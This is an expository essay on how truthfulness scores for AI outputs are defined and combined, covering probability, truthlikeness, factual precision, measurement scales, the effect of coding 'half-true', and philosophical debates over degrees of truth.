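# Truthfulness scores for AI outputs: whether one statement can be truer than another, and how scores are combined

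## What a truthfulness score measures and what "meaningful" means

A truthfulness score is a number for how true an artificial intelligence (AI) system's statements are. Researchers and companies use these scores to compare chatbots, pick the better of two answers, or check whether a new model makes fewer factual mistakes than the old one. To produce a score, a person or a program first grades individual claims, which are single assertions that are either true or false. A combining rule, such as an average, then turns the grades into one number. Both steps are open to dispute, because it isn't obvious that one statement can be truer than another, and even people who agree on every grade can disagree about the combined score.

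*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards against AI falsehoods, covers both steps in one definition, calling a system more truthful "if more of its statements represent the truth more accurately". The paper starts from a stricter notion without degrees, on which a system is truthful if everything it states is true. It then adopts the looser, comparative definition because hardly any system that makes many statements could meet the strict standard, while a system that states nothing meets it trivially.

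The quoted definition uses "more" for both the number of statements that do well ("more of its statements") and how well a single statement does ("more accurately"). Suppose one chatbot gets 95 claims out of 100 exactly right and the other five wildly wrong, while a rival gets 85 exactly right and the other 15 slightly wrong. The definition does not rank them, and doing so requires deciding how to score a slightly wrong claim and how to weigh many small errors against a few large ones. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each claim's accuracy between 0 and 1 and using an exponent to give severe falsehoods more weight. For whole systems, they name two measures, the average frequency of falsehoods and the severity of the worst one, which could well favour different chatbots here.

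The way grades are combined can give two performances different scores even when everyone agrees on every grade. Vietnam's school-leaving examination includes questions with four statements for the candidate to mark true or false. Each question earns 0.1 points for one correct answer, 0.25 for two, 0.5 for three and 1 for all four. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026), which tests language models on this scheme, compares a model with a fixed string of blind guesses over four questions. The model got 3, 2, 3 and 3 statements right and the blind string got 2, 4, 1 and 4, so each had eleven correct answers. At a quarter of a point per correct answer, both would have scored 2.75. Under the official scheme, the blind string scored 2.35 and the model scored 1.75.

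### Four things that 0.7 can stand for

A score of 0.7 may be the probability that a claim is true. Suppose a chatbot states that it will rain in Lagos tomorrow, and an evaluator who has looked at the weather records thinks rain is 70 per cent likely. The 0.7 describes the evidence the evaluator has now. By tomorrow night the claim will have turned out plainly true or plainly false, and the score will be 1 or 0.

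A truthfulness score may instead be a degree of truth, a value from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true) that some philosophers assign to statements themselves, usually vague ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness* gives the example of Alan, who is exactly 179 cm tall. "Alan is tall" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, but it is closer to true, so someone who accepts degrees of truth might well give it 0.7. Measuring Alan again wouldn't change the score, because his exact height is already known.

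The claim that Alan is exactly 178 cm tall is false and not vague, so its degree of truth is 0. Anyone who has measured Alan will also give it probability 0. But it is off by only one centimetre. Philosophers call this closeness to truth, truthlikeness or verisimilitude, and a grader who has it in mind could give the claim a high score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ranks the claim about 178 cm closer to the truth than "Alan is tall", even though "Alan is tall" has a higher degree of truth.

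A claim's closeness to the truth also differs from its probability. There are eight planets, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) compares the false claim that there are nine with the false claim that there are nine billion. The first is much closer to the truth, though an astronomer gives both probability zero. The claim that the number of planets is zero or more is certain, but it is far from the whole truth because it leaves the question almost entirely open. The encyclopedia's *Expected Truthlikeness* concludes that a claim known to be false, such as that there are seven planets, can be closer to the truth than some claims known to be true.

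Scoring how close a statement is to the truth requires a measure of distance, and reasonable measures can rank the same statements differently. In a toy example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the weather has three traits, and it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. A full description's distance from the truth is the number of traits it gets wrong. "It is hot" is compatible with four full descriptions, which have 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. "It is hot and dry" is compatible with two, which have 1 and 2 errors. By average distance, "it is hot" is closer to the truth, at 1 against 1.5. By the sum of the distances, "it is hot and dry" is closer, at 3 against 4, even though it is false and "it is hot" is true.

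A stated probability can also be closer to or further from the truth. If it rains in Lagos, a forecaster who gave a 70 per cent chance of rain did better than one who gave 20 per cent. The Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.64 for the second, and lower is better. Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, treats the accuracy of propositions and the accuracy of probability assignments as the subjects of two separate research programmes, and doubts that they can be joined. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, defends a unified approach against him. So "accuracy", a term central to the 2021 definition, has no single agreed measure.

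Lastly, 0.7 may be the share of true parts. Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography, a program splits it into ten claims, and a reference source supports seven of them. This share is usually called factual precision. *FactCorrector* (2026), a paper on correcting long answers, defines it as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Each claim counts as either supported or not, so 0.7 describes the whole biography rather than any single claim. The share depends on which claims the program extracts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares two such tools, FActScore, which extracts every small fact, and VeriScore, which keeps only claims that can be checked. The same biography can therefore yield a different number of claims, and a different score, with each tool.

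Graders often conflate these quantities. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), a study of language models as graders, the judge rates answers for truthfulness from 1 to 5. A 3 means that the answer "mixes correct and incorrect claims", which concerns the share of claims that are correct, while a 4 means that it has "only minor imprecision", which concerns how close the claims are to the truth. A long answer with nineteen exact claims and one gross error is hard to place on this scale.

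### Scales and permitted rescalings

Which arithmetic makes sense for a score depends on what its numbers represent. The standard vocabulary for this comes from psychology. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and ended in disagreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers would lose no information.

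| Scale | Permitted rescalings | Example | What the numbers record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | hardness of minerals | order only |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius and Fahrenheit | order, and how differences compare |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | length, mass | the above, and ratios |
| Absolute | none | counts, probabilities | the number itself |

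Stevens later added the absolute scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes as a ratio scale with a natural unit. Counting eggs uses an absolute scale because the unit is one egg, and nobody can choose a different one.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this classification into a test. They call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under every permitted rescaling of its numbers. In their example, yesterday's maximum temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's was 110, a ratio of 1.10. In Celsius, the same temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, a ratio of 1.15. "Today's maximum was 1.10 times yesterday's" fails the test because it is true in Fahrenheit but false in Celsius. Ratios of differences pass. If the maxima on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit,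 the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

Comparisons of averages also pass the test if the scale is an interval scale. If every temperature x becomes ax + b, then every mean m becomes am + b, so a January that was warmer on average than February stays warmer. On an ordinal scale the order of the averages can change, because a function that preserves the order of individual values can still stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another. Suppes and Zinnes insist that the test applies to whole statements, so whether one may take an average depends on the scale and on what one then asserts about the average.

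"Meaningless" is a technical term here, and milder than it sounds. The statement about the two days is unambiguously true once someone specifies Fahrenheit, but it is then a fact about the weather relative to an arbitrary unit and zero point, not about the weather alone.

Of the four readings of 0.7, probability and factual precision are on absolute scales, so their numbers need no further justification. Factual precision is exact as a share of claims, but reading it as a measure of truthfulness assumes that a trivial error and a dangerous one count the same. For closeness and degrees of truth, the type of scale is disputed. For ratings, the presumption is against equal steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. The same applies to a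 truthfulness rating from 1 to 5.

### How a code for "half-true" decides the winner

Suppose a fact-checker rates claims as false, half-true or true. Source A makes two half-true claims. Source B makes one true claim and one false one. To compare the sources, the fact-checker assigns each label a number, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and averages each source's numbers.

| Code for "half-true" | Mean of A | Mean of B | Result |
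|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | B ahead |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | A ahead |

Every row keeps the labels in the same order, with false below half-true and half-true below true. If half-true gets the code h, then A's mean is h and B's is always 0.5, so A scores higher than B only when h is above 0.5. The fact-checker therefore decided how the sources would compare when choosing h, before reading any claims.

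If the labels are only ordered, every h between 0 and 1 is equally valid, and "A and B are equally truthful" fails the test. If they sit on an interval scale, the tie at 0.5 holds under every permitted rescaling, but someone must then show that half-true really lies midway between false and true. The label's name is not evidence of this. Some comparisons don't depend on where half-true lies between the two. For example, a source with one true and one half-true claim scores higher than A under every code, though such cases become rarer as the number of claims grows.

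Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) used a code of this kind in *Trust Before Fusion*, a study of how AI systems cope with misleading text and images. They had a language model label each answer as supported, partially supported, uncertain or unsupported, coded the labels as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and averaged them. In a separate audit of single claims, they coded "uncertain" as 0. Under the four-step code, two uncertain answers average 0.25, the same as one partially supported answer and one unsupported answer. If "uncertain" is coded as 0, as in the audit, the two uncertain answers average 0, while the other pair still averages 0.25.

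The logical problem with averaging ordinal scores is clearer than the practical harm. Stevens conceded that such averages, though strictly improper, often lead to fruitful results, and he thought outlawing them would serve no good purpose. He warned that they go wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) is more critical, arguing that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as if the steps were equal, that this produces systematic inversions in the estimated effects, and that more data cannot fix it. The last point is surely right for the two sources above, since a thousand more half-true claims from A would leave its mean at h.

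How to interpret the code for "half-true" depends on whether truth comes in degrees, and there are three main views. On the first, statements have numerical degrees of truth, so a code can get a half-true claim's degree right or wrong. On the second, one statement can be truer than another, but this doesn't require numbers, and some statements may not be comparable. This view fits a remark by Evans and colleagues that evaluators may find it easier to compare statements than to score each one consistently. On the third, truth has no degrees. A claim that people call half-true is then either false but close to the truth, or doubtful, or two claims in one sentence, one of which is false, and the fact-checker has to find out which before giving it a number.

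## The view that statements have numerical degrees of truth

The case for numerical degrees of truth rests mainly on vague words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which we can check by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which may remain unclear even after we count. Chatbots often make vague claims, such as that a city is expensive or a side effect is rare, and a fact-checker with every relevant figure may still be unsure whether they are true. Philosophers call such a case a borderline case of the word. If Alan is a borderline case of "tall", a degree theorist gives "Alan is tall" an intermediate degree of truth.

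Borderline cases lead to an old puzzle, the sorites paradox. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff, 1997) gives this version. A man who weighs 100 pounds is thin, and a thin man who gains an ounce stays thin, so a man of 100 pounds will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. The conclusion is absurd, but it follows from applying one seemingly harmless premise 6,400 times, once for each ounce. Anyone who holds that every statement is simply true or simply false has to reject that premise and accept that some single ounce turns a thin man into one who isn't thin. Epistemicists accept this and add that nobody can find out which ounce it is.

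### Smith's argument from small changes

Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that a correct theory of vagueness needs degrees of truth. He replaces the premise that an ounce makes no difference with a weaker principle, Closeness: if two men are very similar in weight, then "he is thin" said of one is very close in truth to "he is thin" said of the other. These small differences can add up. Suppose the degree of truth falls evenly from 1 at 100 pounds to 0 at 500 pounds. Each ounce then lowers it by about 0.00016, which nobody would notice, but 6,400 ounces lower it to 0. Fermüller (2010), in a review also titled *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, points out that Closeness also explains why the paradox is so tempting, since people who accept it will often act as if an ounce made no difference.

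Two truth values can't satisfy Closeness. In a row of men, each an ounce heavier than the last, the verdict must at some point jump from true to false, the whole length of the scale. Smith calls this the jolt problem. He thinks a third value doesn't help, because truth and falsity are so far apart that nothing could be very close to both. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues (2022), in *Tolerance and degrees of truth*, agree with him about two values but not about three. They argue that if the middle value means "both true and false", neighbours in the row always have a verdict in common, so there is no jolt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step to or from the middle value is still half the length, so the dispute depends on whether sharing a verdict counts as being close.

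An epistemicist will reject Closeness, because she holds that "he is thin" is either true of both neighbours or true of one and false of the other. Fermüller thinks it would be misplaced to accuse Smith of begging the question, because Smith offers Closeness as the core of a theory that must be judged as a whole against its rivals.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't justify a score of 0.7. Smith says he does not know how many degrees of truth Closeness requires, only that it requires a significant number, and that a large finite number might be enough. The argument also doesn't apply to precise claims. "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" can go from true to false with the smallest change in his height, and nobody finds that puzzling. Claims about dates and sums are also precise, so on Smith's theory a chatbot's claim about someone's birth year is either completely true or completely false.

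### Calculating with a half-true statement

If simple statements have degrees of truth, a theory must also give degrees to compound statements. The usual rules go back to the work of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz in the 1920s. Marra (2013) sets them out in full in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness*. In the table, a and b are the degrees of A and B, and the example is a man falling asleep, at the moment when "he is awake" has degree 0.5.

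| Compound | Degree | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | he is not awake | 0.5 |
| A and B | the smaller of a and b | he is awake and he is not awake | 0.5 |
| A or B | the larger of a and b | he is awake or he is not awake | 0.5 |
| if A then B | 1 if b is at least a, otherwise 1 − (a − b) | if he is awake, he is not awake | 1 |

The rule for "if A then B" deducts only the amount by which B is less true than A, which suits the sorites paradox. "If he is thin now, he will be thin an ounce heavier" has a degree of at least 0.9998 at every step, so each premise seems acceptable, but the small shortfalls add up. However, when "he is awake" has a degree of 0.5, the same rule makes "if he is awake, he is not awake" completely true. *Vagueness and many-valued logic* (Dorr 2005) notes the same oddity for a borderline bald man in the three-valued version of the logic. Smith leaves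 this rule out and reads "if A then B" as "not A, or B". This lowers the odd sentence to 0.5, but it does the same to "if he is awake, he is awake".

In *Vagueness* (1994), Timothy Williamson objects to how the rules treat "and". "He is awake and he is not awake" is a contradiction, so it should have degree 0 however sleepy the man is. But under the rules, it is exactly as true as "he is awake".

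Choosing a different formula for "and" won't solve this. At the halfway point, "he is awake" and "he is not awake" both have degree 0.5. Any rule that uses only these degrees must therefore give "he is awake and he is not awake" the same degree as "he is awake and he is awake", but the contradiction ought to get 0 and the repetition 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic has a second, "strong" version of "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. It gives both sentences 0. Dorr gives a similar example without a formal contradiction. If two towers are equally tall, "the left tower is tall and the right tower is not tall" seems plainly false, yet it comes out indeterminate when both towers are borderline cases of "tall".

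Smith accepts the 0.5 and changes the definition of a valid argument. On his definition, an argument is valid if its conclusion has a degree of truth of at least 0.5 whenever all its premises are above 0.5. A contradiction never rises above 0.5, so it never meets the threshold for premises, while "he is awake or he is not awake" never falls below 0.5. For ordinary logical vocabulary, the arguments that are valid on this definition are exactly those that are valid in classical logic.

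In another review of the book, titled *Nicholas JJ Smith*, Williams (2011) calls this ingenious but doubts that it helps. Logic is supposed to guide belief, and people should reject what is inconsistent. Smith also holds that someone who knows a statement is half-true should be 0.5 confident in it, even if it is a contradiction. So the sentence is inconsistent under his logic, but under his theory of belief people should have middling confidence in it. Williams concludes that Smith can avoid this conflict only by giving up the idea that logic tells people what to believe.

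Williams prefers supervaluational degrees of truth. A statement's degree is roughly the share of reasonable ways of making its words precise under which it is true. The man may be awake under half of the precise definitions of "awake", but he is not both awake and not awake under any of them, so the contradiction gets 0. The drawback is that one can no longer calculate the degree of a compound statement from the degrees of its parts.

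*Intransitivity and Vagueness* reaches the same result by counting people instead of definitions. It takes a statement's degree to be the share of people who accept it, and finds that the degrees of two statements then don't determine the degree of their conjunction. Suppose 60 of 100 raters accept "the film is long" and 60 accept "the film is dull". Anywhere from 20 to 60 of them may accept both, so the conjunction's degree may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, but the Łukasiewicz rule would always give 0.6. A fact-checker who uses rater shares as degrees therefore has to ask raters about the whole sentence.

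I think Williamson's objection is decisive against calculating the degree of truth of an "and" statement from only the degrees of its parts, but it doesn't affect the degrees of simple statements. Williams remarks that one can do a lot with those degrees, and that the rules for compounds matter little. Keefe's objection, however, applies to the degrees of simple statements.

### Keefe's comparison with measuring lengths

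Keefe (1998), in *Vagueness by Numbers*, asks whether degrees of truth work like the numbers used to measure physical quantities. Measuring length starts from comparisons. When two rods are laid side by side, either one sticks out or they match. If one rod is at least as long as a second, and the second is at least as long as a third, then the first is at least as long as the third. Also, given any two rods, one is at least as long as the other, a property called connectedness. Because length comparisons have both properties, numbers can record the order of the rods.

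If statements have numerical degrees of truth, then for any two statements, either one is truer than the other or they are equally true. Keefe argues that this requirement, called connectedness, fails. If a coat is between red and orange and a man is of middling height, "the coat is red" doesn't seem truer than "the man is tall", less true, or exactly as true, and a closer look at the coat or the man won't help. The problem can arise with a single word. Grinsell, in *An argument for vagueness with holes*, notes that whether something is a heap depends on at least its height and its width, so there may be no clear answer to whether a tall, narrow pile is more of a heap than a low, wide one.

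A degree theorist could reply that the order exists but nobody can know it. That reply is hard to accept for someone who adopted degrees because she could not believe that a single ounce, which nobody could identify, makes the difference between true and false. Others keep "truer than" but drop the numbers. Marrano, for example, starts from comparisons between pairs of sentences.

Keefe's second argument is that the choice between 0.6 and 0.7 as a statement's degree of truth isn't just a choice of scale, like the choice between 10 inches and 25.4 centimetres for the length of a rod. Because of the theory's rules for compound statements, changing the scale can change which statements are truer. Suppose "the man is tall" has degree 0.6 and "the coat is red" has 0.5. Squaring these degrees gives 0.36 and 0.25, which keeps their order, and squaring leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. But the degree of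 a negation is 1 minus the degree of the original statement. Before the squaring, "the man is not tall" has degree 0.4 and is less true than "the coat is red". Afterwards it has degree 0.64 and is truer.

How freely the degrees can be rescaled depends on the rules for combining statements. With only "and", "or" and "not", one could raise 0.6 to 0.9 as long as one lowered 0.4 to 0.1, because those rules depend only on the order of the degrees and their symmetry around 0.5. Adding the Łukasiewicz "if" makes the scale absolute, meaning that no rescaling is allowed. Marra explains that in this logic any two different degrees for "he is tall" make different sets of compound statements completely true. Changing 0.6 to 0.61 therefore changes whether some compound statement about him is completely true. Each vague statement must then have one correct number, which Keefe finds implausible.

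Keefe suspects that the degree theory gets its appeal from two senses of "coming in degrees". Height comes in degrees, so people may conclude that the truth of "he is tall" does too. In her view, once a number represents a man's height, a further number for his degree of tallness adds nothing. Smith (2003) defends the degree theory against her in *Vagueness by numbers? No worries*. Tallness does seem to differ from height, since a man of 2.20 metres has more height than a man of 2.10 metres but both are completely tall. This shows that tallness levels off where height does not, but it doesn't show that the quantity that levels off is truth.

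### Why 0.322 and not 0.321?

The most familiar complaint about degrees of truth is that nothing seems to determine the one correct number. *Old and new approaches to the Sorites paradox* (2017) describes this as perhaps the main objection to applying them to the paradox. Susan Haack raised it in 1979, asking why a man of 5 feet 10 inches should be tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5. Marra quotes a later version from Keefe, who asks what could determine that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. Smith grants the point and can't see what would make "Bob is bald" true to degree 0.61 rather than 0.62.

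Better instruments would not solve the problem. If two people disagree about whether a coat weighs 1.322 or 1.321 kilograms, a better balance will settle it, but if they disagree about its degree of redness, they can measure the light it reflects as finely as they like and still disagree.

Marra asks whether one could explain what a degree means without using numbers. He can do this for 0.5, because saying that "he is tall" has degree 0.5 amounts to saying that it is exactly as true as "he is not tall", which a speaker could understand. Every fraction has some such formula, but the formulas soon become hard to read. For example, "he is tall" has degree one third when "he is not tall" is exactly as true as "he is tall or he is tall", with a special "or" that adds degrees up to a maximum of 1. It is hard to imagine anyone meaning this in conversation, and 0.322 would need a far longer formula.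 Marra leaves open whether these formulas can explain what the degrees mean.

Logic is of little help to a fact-checker choosing a number for how true a statement is. Marra quotes the logician Petr Hájek, who said that fuzzy logic, the study of reasoning with degrees of truth, is about sound inference and surely not about techniques for assigning degrees to particular statements.

One reply treats the extra precision as a by-product of the mathematics. *Vagueness and mathematical precision* (2002) distinguishes the parts of a model that represent something from those that are artefacts, and counts exact degrees among the artefacts. Similarly, a border drawn on a map has a width, but no strip of land corresponds to it. Keefe (2012), in *Modelling vagueness*, criticises attempts to dismiss unwanted features in this way. Her criticism has force for truthfulness scores, because a defender must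 say how much of their precision is an artefact. When one chatbot's vague claims average 0.71 and another's 0.69, the first chatbot's lead may be an artefact if the second decimal place is.

Another option is to measure truth on an ordinal scale, which *Fuzzy Logic and Higher-Order Vagueness* (Smith 2011) lists among the proposed solutions. Only the order of the degrees then matters, so the question about 0.322 disappears. "And" and "or" still work, because picking the smaller or larger of two degrees requires only their order. Averaging doesn't work, because the result depends on the numbers assigned to the degrees, as when the code for "half-true" decided which of two sources scored higher.

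### Many acceptable assignments

Smith's own solution is fuzzy plurivaluationism. He gives up the idea that language has one correct assignment of degrees of truth. On his view, the way people use words rules out some assignments but leaves many acceptable, and nothing makes any one of these the correct one. In an invented example about comparisons, three assignments are acceptable, and Carl has slightly less hair than Bob.

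| Statement | First assignment | Second assignment | Third assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is bald | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Carl is bald | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Peter is nice | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

"Carl is bald" is truer than "Bob is bald" on every assignment, so the comparison holds even though neither statement has a single degree of truth. "Peter is nice" is truer than "Bob is bald" on two assignments and less true on the third, so their order is not settled. The theory therefore partly answers both Keefe's point about connectedness and the worry about precision.

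Smith's theory replaces the single score with a range, so an average over several claims is also a range. Suppose one source makes two half-true claims and its rival makes one true and one false claim. If acceptable degrees for "half-true" run from 0.4 to 0.6, the first source averages anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and the rival averages 0.5. On Smith's theory, there is then no fact about which source did better. If the rival had made two completely true claims, it would have scored higher on every acceptable assignment of degrees.

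An obvious objection is that the set of acceptable assignments needs a boundary of its own, and it is unclear why 0.55 should be acceptable for Bob when 0.549 is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with twilight, observing that people are as unsure when it begins as they are about where it separates day from night. According to Williams, Smith replies that vagueness and unsettled meaning are different. On this account, degrees explain why truth decreases gradually along a row of men, while unsettled meaning explains why nobody can locate a boundary. Unsettled meaning may also affect the word "acceptable" without making that word vague.

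This division of labour weakens the case for degrees. If "thin" has many acceptable sharp definitions, each with its own cut-off, that already explains why no particular ounce seems decisive. Smith has to add that each of these definitions contains a jolt, so the argument for numbers now depends entirely on Closeness. A reader who accepts a jolt whose location is unsettled doesn't need numerical degrees.

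### Mixing vagueness with uncertainty

Fact-checkers often have to assess a vaguely worded statement without knowing all the facts. For such cases, Smith equates the degree of belief in a statement with its expected degree of truth, a proposal that Keefe (2016) explains and argues against in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that Don's height makes "he is tall" true to degree 0.3, and a 20 per cent chance that he is taller and it is true to degree 0.7. The degree of belief that Don is tall should then be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.38. This would let one truthfulness score cover both uncertain evidence and vague wording.

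Keefe objects that the formula doesn't allow for honest differences in judgement. Bob and Cam can both see Tek and know his exact height, but Bob is more generous with the word "tall". Since neither is uncertain about the facts, the formula makes each man's degree of belief that Tek is tall equal to Tek's degree of tallness, so they can't differ. Yet people do differ like this, and so do graders. Fuzzy plurivaluationism might allow Bob and Cam to follow different acceptable assignments, but the formula then gives a different answer for each assignment, and 0.38 is only one of them. Using an ordinal scale wouldn't solve the problem either, because multiplying degrees by probabilities and adding the results requires more than a ranking.

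Smith (2019), in *Problems of Precision in Fuzzy Theories of Vagueness and Bayesian Epistemology*, explores possible parallels between the objection that exact degrees of truth are too precise and the same objection to exact degrees of belief. The parallel makes exact degrees of truth seem less odd, since many people use exact probabilities. But a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain can compare her forecasts with how often it rains, while no later event will show that "Bob is bald" is true to degree 0.61.

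### Models, measurement and ordinary comparatives

In *Measuring and Modelling Truth*, Smith (2012) asks how logicians' models relate to natural language, and begins with two familiar answers, descriptivism and instrumentalism. According to descriptivism, a model describes language literally, so 0.7 has to correspond to something in the way people use words. According to instrumentalism, a model is only a useful tool. A company may then still adopt 0.7 for some purpose, but it can't cite the logic as evidence that one of its chatbots is more truthful than another. Smith's 2008 book took models to be literal descriptions, so he needed many acceptable assignments of degrees of truth to avoid claiming too much.

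Linguists generally analyse "tall" with degrees of height while keeping every statement simply true or false, so "Tim is taller than Tek" compares two heights. Fermüller thinks most linguists would consider degrees of truth unnecessary for explaining vague language, though not outright wrong. In *These degrees go to eleven* (2022), Cintula, Grimau and colleagues, including Smith, try to remove the linguists' advantage in explaining comparatives by building a version of fuzzy logic that handles them, as well as precise words that still allow "more" and "less". They argue that this logic keeps the fuzzy solution to the sorites paradox, and that the linguists' theory now has to match that solution.

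If their version works, a degree theorist no longer has to choose between explaining "taller" and explaining why no single added ounce makes a thin person stop being thin. That would improve the theory as an account of language, but it helps less with scoring a chatbot. An analysis of "Tim is taller than Tek" does not settle whether "Tim is tall" should score 0.45 or 0.5, and the linguists can explain the same comparison without giving either statement a degree of truth.

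## The view that "truer than" needs no numbers

People often rank things they can't measure. Someone may find one joke funnier than another without knowing what number to give either. Some philosophers think truth works the same way, so one vague statement can be truer than another even though neither has a degree of truth.

Weatherson (2005), in *True, Truer, Truest*, bases a theory of vagueness on the relation "truer than". He keeps the idea that some statements lie between the absolutely true, such as "0 = 0", and the absolutely false, such as "0 = 1". Alan is a borderline case of "tall" if "Alan is tall" lies between the two. But Weatherson rejects assigning numbers to such statements, and he denies that a contradiction can be half true or that every pair of statements can be ranked by how true they are.

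### Two theories with the same numbers

Weatherson doesn't define "truer", and thinks we are no more likely to succeed in defining it than in defining "true". He argues instead that we already understand the word. In the numerical theory with Łukasiewicz's rules, "he is awake" can have degree 0.5, meaning it is half-true. A rival theory could give every statement the same number by the same rules, but treat only 1 as truth and every lower number as a way of being false. Statements with degrees 0.5 and 0.3 would then both be simply false, though in different ways.

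The two theories accept the same logical axioms but differ in other ways. In the sorites paradox, the numerical theory makes each small step almost true, while its rival makes thousands of the steps false. The rival has less trouble with contradictions, because it makes "he is awake and he is not awake" false when "he is awake" has the value 0.5. Weatherson holds that the theories differ only over which statements are truer than which, so anyone who sees the difference must understand "truer". Although the numerical theory is wrong, he thinks we can still learn the meaning of "truer" from it, just as we know what "phlogiston" means from a false theory of burning.

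This argument does show that "truer" has a meaning, but someone who thinks truth has no degrees could accept that, since a word such as "phlogiston" can have a meaning even though nothing fits it. The relation in the numerical theory also differs from the one Weatherson wants. The numerical relation ranks every pair of statements and puts some contradictions above some ordinary claims, and his does neither. If the numerical theory fixes what "truer" means, his own theory is about something else. One can also state the difference between the two theories without a comparative, by saying that only the first allows statements to be partly true.

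His other argument comes from grammar. "Truer" consists of "true" and "-er", and most English adjectives form comparatives this way, so we should assume that "true" does too. Some philosophers have objected that most comparatives rank everything they apply to. He replies that "cuter", "smarter", "smellier" and "tougher" don't. Others have objected that comparatives depend on comparison classes, as when a building is tall for a house but not for a tower, and that "true" has no such classes. He replies that "straight" and "round" don't seem to need them either, yet one line can be straighter than another.

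The grammatical argument may work against Weatherson. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) defends a principle for all genuine comparatives, including "smarter": if an adjective applies meaningfully to two things, then one of them has at least as much of the quality as the other. Logicians use "stronger" in a way that leaves many pairs unranked, since they call one proposition stronger than another when it entails the other and not the reverse. But the paper doesn't count this "stronger" as a genuine comparative, because its meaning doesn't come from combining "strong" with "-er". Weatherson's "truer" also has the logic of an entailment relation. If Dorr and colleagues are right, he can't both derive "truer" from ordinary grammar and leave pairs unranked.

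### Ten constraints and classical logic

In place of a definition, Weatherson gives ten constraints on the relation "at least as true as". In plain words, they come to this:

- Every statement is at least as true as itself. If A is at least as true as B, and B is at least as true as C, then A is at least as true as C.
- "A and B" is the truest statement that is no truer than A and no truer than B. "A or B" is the least true statement that is at least as true as both.
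- "Not" reverses the order, and two negations cancel out.
- There is an absolutely true statement and an absolutely false one, and every contradiction is absolutely false.
- "Everything is F" works like a long "and", and "something is F" like a long "or".
- The language has an "if" such that "if B then A" is absolutely true exactly when A is at least as true as B. "If A and B, then C" is exactly as true as "if A, then if B then C".

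These constraints lead to classical logic. "He is awake and he is not awake" is absolutely false because it is a contradiction. "Not" reverses the order, so the contradiction's negation, which amounts to "he is awake or he is not awake", is absolutely true. This holds even while the man is falling asleep, when neither half need be absolutely true. Łukasiewicz's rules can score the same "or" statement as low as 0.5. If a valid argument is one whose conclusion must be at least as true as its premises taken together, then adding the constraint on "if" makes exactly the classically valid arguments valid, at least in a language without the word "truer".

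Weatherson counts this as a large advantage. Some principles that look indisputable fail in Łukasiewicz logic, such as "if A is so, and B is so if A is, then B is so". This principle is only half-true when A has degree 0.5 and B has degree 0.

An order with this structure behaves like a collection of sets, where one set ranks above another if it contains everything in the other and more. Ken Akiba's theory uses actual sets. According to the abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for Weatherson's paper, Akiba identifies a statement's value with the set of precise readings of its words on which it is true. "Bob is tall" is then truer than "Alan is tall" if it is true on all the same readings and some others. Williams's supervaluational degrees count the readings instead, which always produces a ranking, even though often neither set contains the other. Weatherson treats the readings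 only as a helpful guide, because using them presupposes that we can say which ones are acceptable.

### Why some pairs have no ranking

The constraints imply that "truer" can't rank every pair of statements if any statement lies between true and false. Suppose "he is awake" lies between true and false and is at least as true as "he is not awake". Then "he is not awake" is at most as true as either half of "he is awake and he is not awake". So it is at most as true as the whole contradiction, which is absolutely false. But if "he is not awake" is absolutely false, "he is awake" is absolutely true, which contradicts the supposition. The opposite ranking makes "he is awake" absolutely false, which also contradicts it. So neither statement is at least as true as the other.

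At least one of four assumptions must be false: that statements can be completely ranked by how true they are, that the rules for "and" and "not" hold, that contradictions are false, and that some statements fall between true and false. Supporters of the numerical theory reject the falsity of contradictions, and epistemicists deny that any statements fall between true and false. Weatherson rejects the complete ranking, which he finds by far the least plausible of the four.

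Weatherson's theory leaves every borderline statement unranked against its own negation. Even when a man is almost fully awake, "he is awake" is not truer than "he is not awake". This result is more radical than Keefe's objection that nobody can rank "the coat is red" against "the man is tall" when the coat is reddish and the man is of middling height.

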